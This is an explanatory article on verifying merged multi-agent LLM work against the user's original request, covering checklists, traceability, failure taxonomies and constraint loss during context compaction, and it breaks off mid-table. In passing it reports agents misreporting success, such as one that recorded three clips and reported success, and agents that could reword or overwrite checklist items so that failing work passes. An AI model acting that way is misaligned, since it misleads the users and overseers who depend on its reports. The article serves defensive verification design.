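# Checking merged AI agent work against the original user request

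## What it means to check a merged result against the original request

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent divides a user's request, hands the pieces to other agents and merges what they send back. Checking the merged result against the original request means rereading the user's own words and checking whether the result delivers each thing they asked for. Checking the pieces separately can't replace this, because every piece can be correct while the merged result is wrong.

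An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools (a database, a code editor, a web browser) and reading the results. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the request, splits it up, assigns the parts and merges the results; a subagent does one part. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and controls when it may stop. The original request is the user's own words, plus any attachments and later changes from the user. A requirement is one condition that the finished work, or the way it is done, must meet. Some requirements are side constraints, which govern how the agents work without changing the goal. Others are unstated, meaning the user expects them but did not write them down.

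### From one request to several parts and back

The orchestrator reads the request and divides it into parts, usually by type of work (data, interface, documentation) rather than sentence by sentence. For each part, it writes a brief that describes the work to a subagent. Passing the work and instructions to the subagent is called a handoff. The subagent usually sees only the brief and the files and tools it has been given, not the user's message. It does the work, checks its result against the brief, and returns the result or a short report. The orchestrator then merges the parts.

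The parts of a multi-agent task can run in different orders. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair failing multi-agent runs, distinguishes sequential, parallel and dynamic workflows. In a sequential workflow, one part feeds the next. A parallel workflow combines separate branches, and a dynamic one chooses further work as results come in.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user writes:

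> Build a page on our internal dashboard that shows monthly refund totals for 2025 by region. Leave out test accounts, use the same colours as the sales page, and let managers download the figures as CSV. Don't change the database schema, and show me a draft before you publish.

The orchestrator sets up three subagents, one each for the query, the page and the export. The query returns monthly refund totals by region, without test accounts, and passes its check. The page displays those totals in the right colours and also passes. The export produces a CSV file (a plain-text table that any spreadsheet can open), which opens cleanly and adds up to the refund records behind it, so it passes too. But the page totals 124,000 and the CSV 131,200. The difference of 7,200 consists of refunds to test accounts, which the export includes because its subagent did everything in its brief but was never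 told to exclude them.

### How correct parts make a wrong whole

The test-account rule reached only one of the two parts that needed it. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the answer to "did somebody deal with test accounts?" is yes.

A requirement can also end up assigned to no subagent. "Let managers download" implies that something must control who may download, but the page subagent and the export subagent could each reasonably leave that to the other. Work that lies between two parts is especially likely to be missed. Sun and colleagues tested a travel planner, among other applications, and in 114 of its 300 tasks the itinerary lacked routes between the listed activities.

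Other requirements apply to the whole result rather than to any one part. "Show me a draft before you publish" applies to whoever publishes, which is none of the three subagents. A budget also applies to the whole. In the running example of Sun and colleagues, a family wants a trip for at most $3,000. One agent finds lodging and transport options, and another combines $2,880 of lodging and $720 of transport into a plan that costs $3,600. Both records are accurate, and checking either one alone could not reveal the overrun, because the limit applies to their sum, which does not exist until the merge.

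Safety engineers know this pattern from older systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where human judgment has to enter autonomous systems, cites accidents that arose from interactions among controllers even though every component worked as designed. It concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

Sun and colleagues ran 30 open-source multi-agent applications on 9,000 tasks. Without repair, the applications met the task's requirements 58.01% of the time. That rate fell to 52.54% when the repair system could correct only single actions, using the inputs each action already had, and rose to 84.76% when it could also add or revise work elsewhere in the task. The comparison varied the repair and held the checking fixed, so it shows that the remedy often lies outside the part where the fault appears, but it doesn't isolate the value of the final check.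 The results also call for caution because a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, both ran the applications and judged the outcomes that no program could test.

Failures of this sort also tend to be easy to miss. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that erroneous runs often finish without a hard error signal. The refunds export likewise causes no crash, and the file looks fine.

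### How small losses add up

If the finished product meets each requirement in the request with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, it meets all 7 requirements of a short request with probability 0.70, and all 20 requirements of a longer one with probability 0.36. To meet all 20 requirements 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one with probability 0.9974, missing about one in 390.

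Even careful agents can produce a rate of 0.95. A requirement can be lost when the orchestrator reads the request, assigns the requirement to a part or writes the brief, when the subagent does the work, or during the merge. If each of these five steps preserves the requirement with probability 0.99, it reaches the merged result with probability 0.951.

The formula's weak assumption is that requirements are lost independently. A brief that omits one rule may well omit the rule next to it, and when losses cluster, more runs come through with nothing missing. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that all requirements survive is between 0.65 and 0.95 for 7 requirements, and between 0 and 0.95 for 20. The average number lost is the same with or without independence, at 0.35 for the short request and 1 for the long one. The formula is therefore best read as an illustration of why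 a high score per requirement is weak evidence that every requirement survived.

Benchmarks show the same gap between succeeding at individual parts and succeeding at all of them together. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that agents that do well on parts of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole. Its starkest example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark that tests planning multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of models with external verifiers and critics reached about 65%. These results come from early models and scores have surely changed since, but the gap between meeting individual constraints and meeting all of them carries over.

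### Tracing forwards and backwards

Software engineers had this problem long before language models, and they call the remedy requirements traceability. *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement" in both directions, from its origin through development to use and back.

Forward tracing of merged agent work starts from the request and checks that each requirement has a result, which finds omissions. Backward tracing starts from the product and checks each result for a matching requirement, which finds additions. For example, if the export subagent had also set up a weekly email of the refund figures, every requirement could still have a result, and only backward tracing would find the unrequested email.

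The answer to the forward question depends on how strictly it is asked. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which describes a system that generates engineering models from requirements, measures coverage as the share of requirements with at least one linked result. Coverage was 0.98 or higher in the layers that describe the architecture, and 0.67 in the layer that describes behaviour for two of the three models tested. The refunds example would score well by that measure, because the test-account rule is linked to the query. But one linked result is not enough for a rule that several parts must obey. The checker has to ask the forward question about every part to which the requirement applies, and then inspect each linked result, since a link only shows where to look.

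Gotel and Finkelstein drew a second distinction that may be more useful for agent teams. They separated what happens to a requirement after it enters the written specification from what happens before, as people's original statements are turned into that document. Existing tools mostly covered the later stage, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier one. This finding is based on a year of focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation with more than 100 practitioners, so it reflects experienced people's judgment of where their problems arose rather than a count of defects.

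In an agent team, the briefs serve as the specification. Checking the CSV file against the export brief only tests whether the file follows the brief, and it does. The error is that the brief doesn't match the user's request, which a check that starts from the brief cannot find.

Tracing by hand has always taken a lot of work, which is one reason people skipped it, and *TraceLLM* (2026) still describes it as labour-intensive and error-prone. Language models can now do much of the linking themselves. In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a five-agent programming team. One agent, the validator, maintains a graph from requirements to design to code, looks for missing links, and sends the gaps back for correction. As an example of what can be missed without this check, they describe how an older agent team, ChatDev, wrote code for a tourism system that followed the main flow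 of events but left out the entry condition that the agency has logged in.

Chen and colleagues then removed their agents one at a time, on 58 use cases from that tourism system. Without the validator, the share of test cases whose function a judging model could find in the code fell from 54.78% to 39.91%. Without the agent that writes and runs tests, the share of test cases that the code passed when run fell from 47.19% to 13.9%. Tracing evidently establishes that code exists for a requirement, while testing establishes that the code works.

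The design has the kind of gap that Gotel and Finkelstein described. Before tracing starts, another agent rewrites the use case into a standard form, and the graph begins from the rewritten version. If the rewriting changes the meaning of a condition, the program can be wrong even if every later link is sound. The validator also reports missing links only from requirement to design and from design to code, so it can miss a feature that no requirement called for.

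### The 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley, was the first large attempt to classify the failures of agent teams. The researchers collected traces, the full logs of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six expert annotators derived categories of failure from 150 of these traces and refined the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) The finished scheme has fourteen failure modes in three groups, and a language model then applied it to 1,642 traces.

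| Group | Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
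| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Ignored task specifications account for 11.8% of recorded failures and the three verification modes together for 23.5%, so a little over a third of the failures bear directly on whether the result matches the request. The percentages for all the modes add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of failures. They don't measure how often a run goes wrong, and a single run can contribute several failures.

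The refunds error is harder to place in this table. The system as a whole disobeyed the specification, but the export subagent followed its instructions, and the error could equally be classed as the orchestrator withholding information, a mode with a share of 0.85%. Later annotators had similar difficulties. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condensed the scheme into four categories and trained its annotators on labelled examples, but still reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category of a failure. The individual percentages are therefore less reliable than the list of failure types.

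These proportions also come from runs of older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The kinds of failure have changed less. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) sorted low-scoring runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro into three recurring types, including one in which the agent understands the task but stops before it has fully validated the work.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies twenty failure modes in more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents act for different people or organisations and hide information from one another, so the setting is harsher than a team working for a single user. Still, two of the failure modes resemble the problems with the refunds page. When agents delegated tasks, they dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions their own principals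 had set, such as price ceilings and approval gates. The researchers also found no case in any of the runs of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. An orchestrator that skipped this check would accept "export complete, totals verified" from its subagent and merge the file.

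## Turning the request into a checklist before work starts

A checklist makes it harder to lose a rule like the one about test accounts in the refunds example. It lists requirements, each worded so that a checker can judge it met or not met. (If the items also have weights or grades, the list is a rubric.) The orchestrator writes the checklist before it sets up any subagents, because the subagents' briefs will draw on it and adding a missing requirement is much easier then than after three subagents have finished.

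### From message to list

1. Copy the request word for word, with its attachments, into a file that every later step can open. All the items that follow are interpretations, and nobody can spot a wrong interpretation without the original wording.
2. Split the text into single conditions. If one half of an item could hold while the other half fails, the item needs splitting.
3. Keep every quantifier, name and number. "Each region" must not become "regions", and "2025" must not become "the past year".
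4. Next to each item, write the user's words that it comes from.
5. Mark the item as essential or minor. A missed essential item blocks completion. A missed minor item doesn't, provided the agent tells the user about it.
6. Mark whether the item concerns the result or the way of working.
7. Where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, show the user the list and ask for corrections.

The refunds request yields seven items.

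| Item | Condition | User's words | Weight | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A page on the internal dashboard shows a refund total for each month of 2025 | "monthly refund totals for 2025" | Essential | Result |
| R2 | The totals are split by region | "by region" | Essential | Result |
| R3 | Every refund figure delivered excludes test accounts | "Leave out test accounts" | Essential | Result |
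| R4 | The page has the same colours as the sales page | "use the same colours as the sales page" | Minor | Result |
| R5 | Managers can download the figures as CSV | "let managers download the figures as CSV" | Essential | Result |
| R6 | The database schema stays unchanged | "Don't change the database schema" | Essential | Way of working |
| R7 | The user sees a draft before publication | "show me a draft before you publish" | Essential | Way of working |

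The wording of R3 matters most because "every refund figure delivered" covers the CSV file as well as the page. If the orchestrator had written "the query excludes test accounts", the checklist would have repeated the mistake in the briefs, and the faulty export would have passed.

R5 is coarser than step 2 allows because it combines a working download with a limit on who may use it. A checker who clicks the button, receives a file and ticks R5 has tested only the download. The orchestrator can split the item into R5a and R5b. R1 also combines several things (the place, the measure and the year), but splitting it would help less because anyone who opens the page would notice a wrong year.

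Writing the list also exposes ambiguities in the message. "Monthly" could refer to the month of the refund or the month of the original sale, and the two give different totals. The user can read the seven lines in less than a minute and settle the question in one reply. Without step 7, the query subagent would probably pick one meaning and never mention it.

### Splitting without losing or adding conditions

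Several research groups have published the instructions they give a model for turning a request into a checklist. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Google and the University of Hong Kong, checks the work of agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. It has a model write one checkable fact per requirement and take quantities literally, so "take one video" means that exactly one new video exists. In one case, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one, then reported success. Two other automatic checkers accepted the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media store and rejected it. The run would have passed a looser item such as "a video exists".

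The same instructions keep the model from making an item narrower than the request. An item must not name a folder if the user asks for a photo, or specify "0" if the user asks for the lowest setting. Sun, Yu and colleagues separate what the user requires from where a checker looks for evidence. When a user wants to save a note, the requirements are its text and that it persists, while the directory is only a place to look.

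For the refunds page, suppose the database marks test accounts in a column called `is_test`. That name belongs in a note to whoever checks R3 rather than in R3, because some older test accounts might be recognisable only by their email domain. If R3 said "exclude rows where `is_test` is true", the result could meet it and still break the user's rule. VeriCUA inspects the application before it writes any requirements, which helps it find such details. An orchestrator can do the same by reading the schema and opening the sales page first.

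Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at Cohere instead used checklists to train a model to follow instructions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, they ask a model to write an exhaustive list of yes/no questions, with the most important first. The answers should all be yes if and only if a response is fully correct, so the list excludes questions about merely desirable qualities. Most lists have five to eight questions.

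They name four ways such lists go wrong: splitting the request too little, splitting it too much, adding spurious items and leaving items out. One of their examples is a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". The question "Is the response engaging?" is spurious, because the user never asked for that. Another bad question covers both mentioning Paris and using three bullet points. It also drops "exactly", so a response with four bullet points might pass.

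An ordered list doesn't show where the essential items end. Soft-SVeRL doesn't need that cutoff, because every question on its list is supposed to be essential. VeriCUA labels each requirement hard or soft, which suits a request like the refunds one better. R4 has to be on the list because the user asked for matching colours, but a slightly wrong shade of blue probably shouldn't delay the page.

The two systems also combine their items differently. Soft-SVeRL's basic score is the fraction of items a response meets. Strict success is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise. A refunds page that misses only R3 scores 6/7, or 0.86, by the first measure and 0 by the second. Partial credit is useful in training because it separates a near miss from a total failure. VeriCUA's rule is safer for deciding whether work is finished, because it reports success only when the evidence supports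 every hard requirement, and soft items cannot make up for a missed hard one.

For recorded runs, VeriCUA also has the model write three candidate lists and merge them in a fourth call; for live machines, the model merges two. This should catch a condition that one draft skipped, but it helps little if the model misreads a sentence every time.

### The case for listing only end states, and its cost

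VeriCUA's instructions restrict the list to the machine's final state and exclude the procedure. This is sensible because agents can reach the same correct state by different routes. A model that writes requirements may invent steps, such as a particular button the agent "must have clicked", and a list with such items would make a checker reject good work.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a planning agent that turns a short prompt into a product specification. Rajasekaran told the agent to define the deliverables but leave the technical details open, because a wrong technical detail in the specification would carry over into everything built on it.

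Both arguments are about steps that a model makes up. In the refunds request, however, the user wrote two conditions on how the work should be done, and neither would fit well in a list of end states. The list would omit R7, because a page published after a draft looks the same as a page published without one.

R6 could stay on the checklist, depending on its wording. "The schema is the same as before the work began" describes an end state, and VeriCUA allows comparisons with a record made before the run. But somebody has to save a copy of the schema first, and a model asked to describe the finished dashboard may leave the item out. Even with the copy, an agent could alter a table, break another team's report for an hour, change the table back and still pass the check.

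Step 4 of the procedure is a better filter. It keeps an item about how to do the work only if the user's words support it. For example, R7 stays because the user wrote "Show me a draft before you publish", but an item such as "write the query as a stored view" is removed because nothing in the message supports it. VeriCUA needs this filter less because it mostly judges benchmark tasks whose official checkers examine the machine's resulting state.

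The label from step 6 also affects timing. A checker can test R1 to R5 on the merged result, but the R7 check has to stop the orchestrator just before it publishes, and R6 requires a copy of the schema made before the first subagent starts.

### Keeping the list fixed during the work

VeriCUA writes its requirements after the agent has finished, which works for an outside checker. But a checklist meant to guide the work has to be written before the work starts, so the agents using it may be able to edit it.

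Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) addresses this problem for coding projects that take many sessions. A first agent turns the request, such as one for a clone of the chat program Slack, into a file of features. Anthropic's example had more than 200, all initially marked "failing". According to Seven Mental, a Chinese-language site that summarises the post, each entry has a category, a description, test steps and a true-or-false field called "passes". The coding agent may change only that field and may not delete or edit the test descriptions. In each session it picks one feature, builds it, tests it from end to end and updates the entry.

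Because every feature starts as failing, an agent that stops early leaves a visible list of unfinished items. On a list without status, a forgotten feature looks the same as a finished one. The ban on editing also prevents an agent from making an item pass by rewording it. Without the ban, an agent struggling with the export could change R3 to "the page excludes test accounts" and truthfully mark it as passing.

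The ban works only if something enforces it. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference page about a talk on this design, the team stored the list as JSON, a strict format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown, a light format for text documents. The page adds that the format can't prevent destructive edits. A harness could prevent them by keeping the file where the coding agent can't write to it and giving the agent a single command that updates an item's status. The user still needs a way to change the list when the request changes, and each change should include the new wording that justifies it.

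Setting a checklist before work starts also locks in anything its author added to the request. Rajasekaran gave the 2026 planner one sentence asking for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner returned a specification with 16 features in ten stages, including music, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links. The additions were deliberate, because the planner had instructions to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features. A user who types one line hoping for a rich application may well be pleased with them.

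But such a specification mixes what the user asked for with what the planner added. The user asked for the sprite editor but not the music, yet each counts as one feature, so a run that delivered only the music would look as complete as one that delivered only the sprite editor. Keeping the planner's additions on a separate list is safer. A later section covers the harder case of items the user expected but didn't write down.

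A requested item can be broken into finer tests without adding to the request. Before each stage of the game maker, the agent that built the software and a second agent that tested it agreed on what "done" would mean. The stage for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. These criteria spell out a feature the user named, so they can go under that item in the checklist.

### Assigning items to the parts

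A complete checklist can still fail if a requirement reaches only some of the parts of the work it applies to. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) address this in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* with VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks along with the plan. For each subtask, the planner specifies the instruction, the names and formats of the inputs and outputs, and a set of checks. Each check is either a Python assertion, which fails if a condition is false, or a plain-language criterion for a model to judge. If any check fails, the subagent receives the error and tries again, up to three times by default. If the subtask still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

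One of their examples, a competition problem, shows what a well-placed check can do. It asks whether some real number *x* fails to solve

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

for every value of *a*. Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and the subagent offered both as answers. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is zero too, so the equation holds for every *a*, which is the opposite of what the problem asks. A generic checker saw only the previous step and approved −2. VeriMAP's planner had passed the result of the first step to the third and written a program to test each candidate, which exposed the error. On the next attempt, the subagent corrected it.

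The design depends heavily on the planner. VeriMAP's subagents never receive the original task, because Xu and colleagues wanted to keep each job small. If the planner attached R3 to the query but left out the export, R7 would have no subtask to attach to, and every check would still pass.

A grid with the items as rows and the parts as columns would catch both problems. The orchestrator marks every part an item applies to, so R3 gets marks under both the query and the export. If a row has no marks, as with R7, the orchestrator must handle that item itself.

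### How good generated lists are

Dash and colleagues measured the quality of generated checklists by their effect on training. They trained a small model, Command R7B, by reinforcement learning, using a second model, the verifier, to score each of its answers against a checklist. The training requests came with a list of their true constraints, such as length limits and forbidden words, so the researchers could compare generated checklists with correct ones. They then tested the trained model on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests whose constraints a program can check.

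The model scored 73.89% before training. After 200 training steps it reached the following scores.

| Source of the checklist | With a 20B verifier | With a 120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek R1, a stronger model | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true constraints | 85.90% | 86.58% |

DeepSeek R1's checklists delivered 71% of the improvement that the true constraints produced with a 20-billion-parameter verifier, and 80% with a 120-billion-parameter one. The small model's own checklists delivered 10% and 56%. So it matters a good deal which model writes the checklist, and an orchestrator should probably give the job to the strongest model it has.

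These figures don't show how many items the generated checklists missed or invented. They may also understate the checklists' quality for a user. The true constraints on IFEval cover only what a program can test, so a sensible question such as "Is each bullet point about Paris?" gets no credit. Both such questions and real mistakes contribute to the gap between the second and third rows.

When VeriMAP's checks pass a wrong result, they may have missed a requirement, and when they reject a correct one, they may have included a requirement that the task did not. Xu and colleagues compared the planner's checks with a generic verifier, a model that judges each result against the subtask's instruction. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, the generic verifier wrongly passed 71.62% of the tasks. The team of agents using it solved only the other 28.38%, so the verifier must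 have approved every wrong program. It never triggered a new plan that could have helped, and the team scored the same with and without replanning.

VeriMAP's checks reduced wrong passes to 22.97% of those tasks, but they also rejected correct work on 21.62%, while the generic verifier had rejected no correct work. The same pattern appeared on HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, where wrong passes fell from 13.51% to 2.14% and wrong rejections rose from 0.68% to 18.57%. Most checks on both benchmarks were Python programs, which leave little room for a model to misjudge an item, so the wrong rejections more likely occurred because the planner wrote checks stricter than the task.

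Mathematics was harder for both methods. On Olympiad problems, VeriMAP's checks wrongly passed 55.40%, compared with 65.40% for the generic verifier. A planner that cannot solve a problem has trouble writing a check that detects a wrong solution.

Each item added to a checklist is another chance to reject good work. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the 20B verifier approved 87.3% of the constraints that a response had met and 28% of those it had broken. If its errors were independent, it would approve all seven items of a flawless result only 39% of the time. Sun, Yu and colleagues saw a related effect on phone tasks, where VeriCUA recognised fewer successful runs as the number of hard requirements grew. This is a reason to split items only where the parts can fail separately, and to use a program for any item that a program can test.

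### Whether a list improves the work

The VeriMAP experiments come closest to comparing a team with explicit criteria to one without them. In both versions, a planner divides the task, GPT-4o mini completes the parts, and a verifier checks each result. The table shows how many percentage points VeriMAP gained or lost with each of three planners, compared with the version that uses a generic verifier.

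| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | +0.6 | −10.0 | −14.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +5.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | +12.2 | +12.2 | +10.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.6 | +6.0 | +11.0 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | +12.2 | +11.5 | +9.6 |

The planner's checks helped on programming and mathematics, where most of the checks were programs. On the news questions, they helped very little with one planner and clearly hurt results with the other two. In the news runs that Xu and colleagues profiled, nearly all the checks were plain-language criteria, and they wrongly passed slightly more answers than the generic verifier did. The refunds page is closer to the programming tasks, because a program can compare totals, search for test accounts and compare two copies of a schema.

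The table doesn't completely isolate the effect of the checks, because having to write them also changed the plans, as the equation example shows. A gain over another team also doesn't mean that the team was worth setting up. A single agent running on GPT-4.1 solved 40.8% of the Olympiad problems, while VeriMAP solved 41.2% with GPT-4.1 as its planner, although it used a cheaper model to do the actual work.

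All these models are old, and some of the benefit seems to shrink as models improve. In the Soft-SVeRL experiments, full-length training with checklists beat training with a single overall judgment by 3.4 points when the 20B verifier did the scoring, but with the 120B verifier the overall judgment was better by 0.6 points. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a similar shift for planning, which is related to listing requirements but not the same. Across four models and two benchmarks, planning made weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced cost for stronger ones. It also changed when agents stopped working.

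Rajasekaran's observations only partly fit this pattern. With a more capable model, Opus 4.6, he could drop the division into stages, but he kept the planner. Without it, the agent began building straight from the prompt and produced an application with fewer features. Anthropic observed this in its own harness, not in a controlled trial, and the number of features is weak evidence of whether the agent built the requested ones.

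He also noticed that the wording of criteria affects the work itself. In a separate web design experiment, the agent that built the pages saw the grading criteria before starting. Even before any grader feedback, its first attempts were better than those made without the criteria. But a phrase about museum quality pushed the designs towards one particular look. Subagents that read the checklist will be influenced by its wording in the same way, which is another reason to stay close to the user's words.

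## When context compaction deletes the user's instructions

An agent that wrote a good checklist at the start can still lose it halfway through. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every message, file and tool result uses some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model, in a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out "show me a draft before you publish", the agent continues without that instruction, and nothing in its context indicates that anything is missing.

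### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent.

1. The harness counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the conversation so far, including tool results.
2. When the count passes a threshold somewhat below the window's limit, the harness sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
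3. The summary takes the place of the conversation.
4. The agent continues from the summary, adding new responses and tool results, until the count passes the threshold again.
5. The model writes the next summary from the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

Because of step 5, a rule missing from the first summary can't return in the second unless the user repeats it or the harness keeps a copy elsewhere. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode also carry the summary forward, although Claude Code and OpenCode can trim old tool output first. After compacting, Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

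The full conversation usually still exists on disk, but agents don't summarise it afresh at every step because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most summaries are much shorter, which removes nearly all of the writing time, but reading the history would still cost $8 each time.

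They also prove that writing a summary is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory. One party sends a message of limited length without knowing what question a second party will have to answer from that message alone. In the refunds example, the question is "may I publish now?", and the model may have written the summary hours before the question comes up.

### Why repeated compaction is worse

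If each summary kept 91% of the rules that reached it, 75% would be left after three rounds.

Zahn and Chana (2026) measured a steeper loss in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They mentioned 20 project constraints once each, in passing, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns, then alternated between summarising it and adding more work. The first summary preserved 91% of the constraints, the second 62% and the third 46%. Overall compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over these rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from that of heavier compression.

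The model gave no sign of the loss and kept working with ordinary defaults, such as three retries where the project required seven. A separate database kept all 20 constraints, as expected, since no model rewrites the text stored there.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. It predicts that this won't happen where the system keeps raw copies and can look up a dropped detail.

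### What disappears from the refunds request

Suppose the orchestrator's window fills while the export subagent is still working. The summary might read:

> The goal is a dashboard page that shows monthly 2025 refund totals by region, excludes test accounts, uses the sales page's colours, and has a CSV download for managers. The query and page are done, and the CSV export is in progress. The next steps are to merge the parts, check the totals, and publish.

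The summary keeps R1 to R5 but drops R6, the ban on changing the database schema, and R7, the draft. Losing R6 may do no harm, since the query is finished and the export is unlikely to touch the schema. Losing R7 matters almost immediately, because the summary still includes "publish" without the condition on it. No other agent on the team knows about the draft, because the subagents never saw the user's message.

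Even with a worse summary, the agent could work out most of R1 to R5 from its files. The query groups refunds by region and filters out test accounts, and the page's stylesheet contains the colours. But no file shows that the user said "show me a draft".

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why models drop such instructions first. A model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without R7 even though the work will then be incorrect.

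### How often side constraints survive one compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They wrote 15 side constraints of five kinds, covering the agent's actions, what information it may reveal, how it works, how it chooses between equally good options, and the form of its replies. One constraint, for example, is to draft emails but never send them.

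The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. That made 750 tests per setting for most compactors. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, which had fewer tests. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the shortened text still contained the constraint as an instruction. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's in all 50 sampled cases.

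| Compactor | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less informative tokens) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4, Anthropic prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3, Anthropic prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
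| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

These 24 results average 17%, the figure that Wang and colleagues report. They range from total loss to almost no loss, and some come from two methods that don't write summaries. Without those two methods, the average is 23%.

The prompt had a large but inconsistent effect. The Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The Anthropic prompt has a more general request for the current state, next steps and anything else useful. With GPT-5.4-mini, the Pi prompt raised retention from 26% to 98% on research histories but lowered it from 28% to 7% on chat. The chat histories are unusual because each joins about 128 separate conversations, so the constraint comes from a long-finished exchange on another subject.

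Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use histories with the Pi prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. A user's original request is normally in the first message, where constraints were lost most often. Retention was higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use setting.

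Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive compaction by labelling it as important. In one comparison using the Anthropic prompt, this raised gpt-oss-120b's retention from 9% to 22%. Repeating the constraint also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten statements, but few users will repeat an instruction ten times.

To check that the loss wasn't caused by inserting artificial rules, the researchers also tested the compactors on 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using recordings of coding agents working on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. The researchers found them partly by searching for particular phrases, and 89 of the 126 came from paragraphs with wording such as "do not" or "never", so the sample leans heavily towards prohibitions.

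### Losses in longer runs and real sessions

Salle and colleagues studied newer models over many compactions. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each rule.

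On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, though the models differed widely.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

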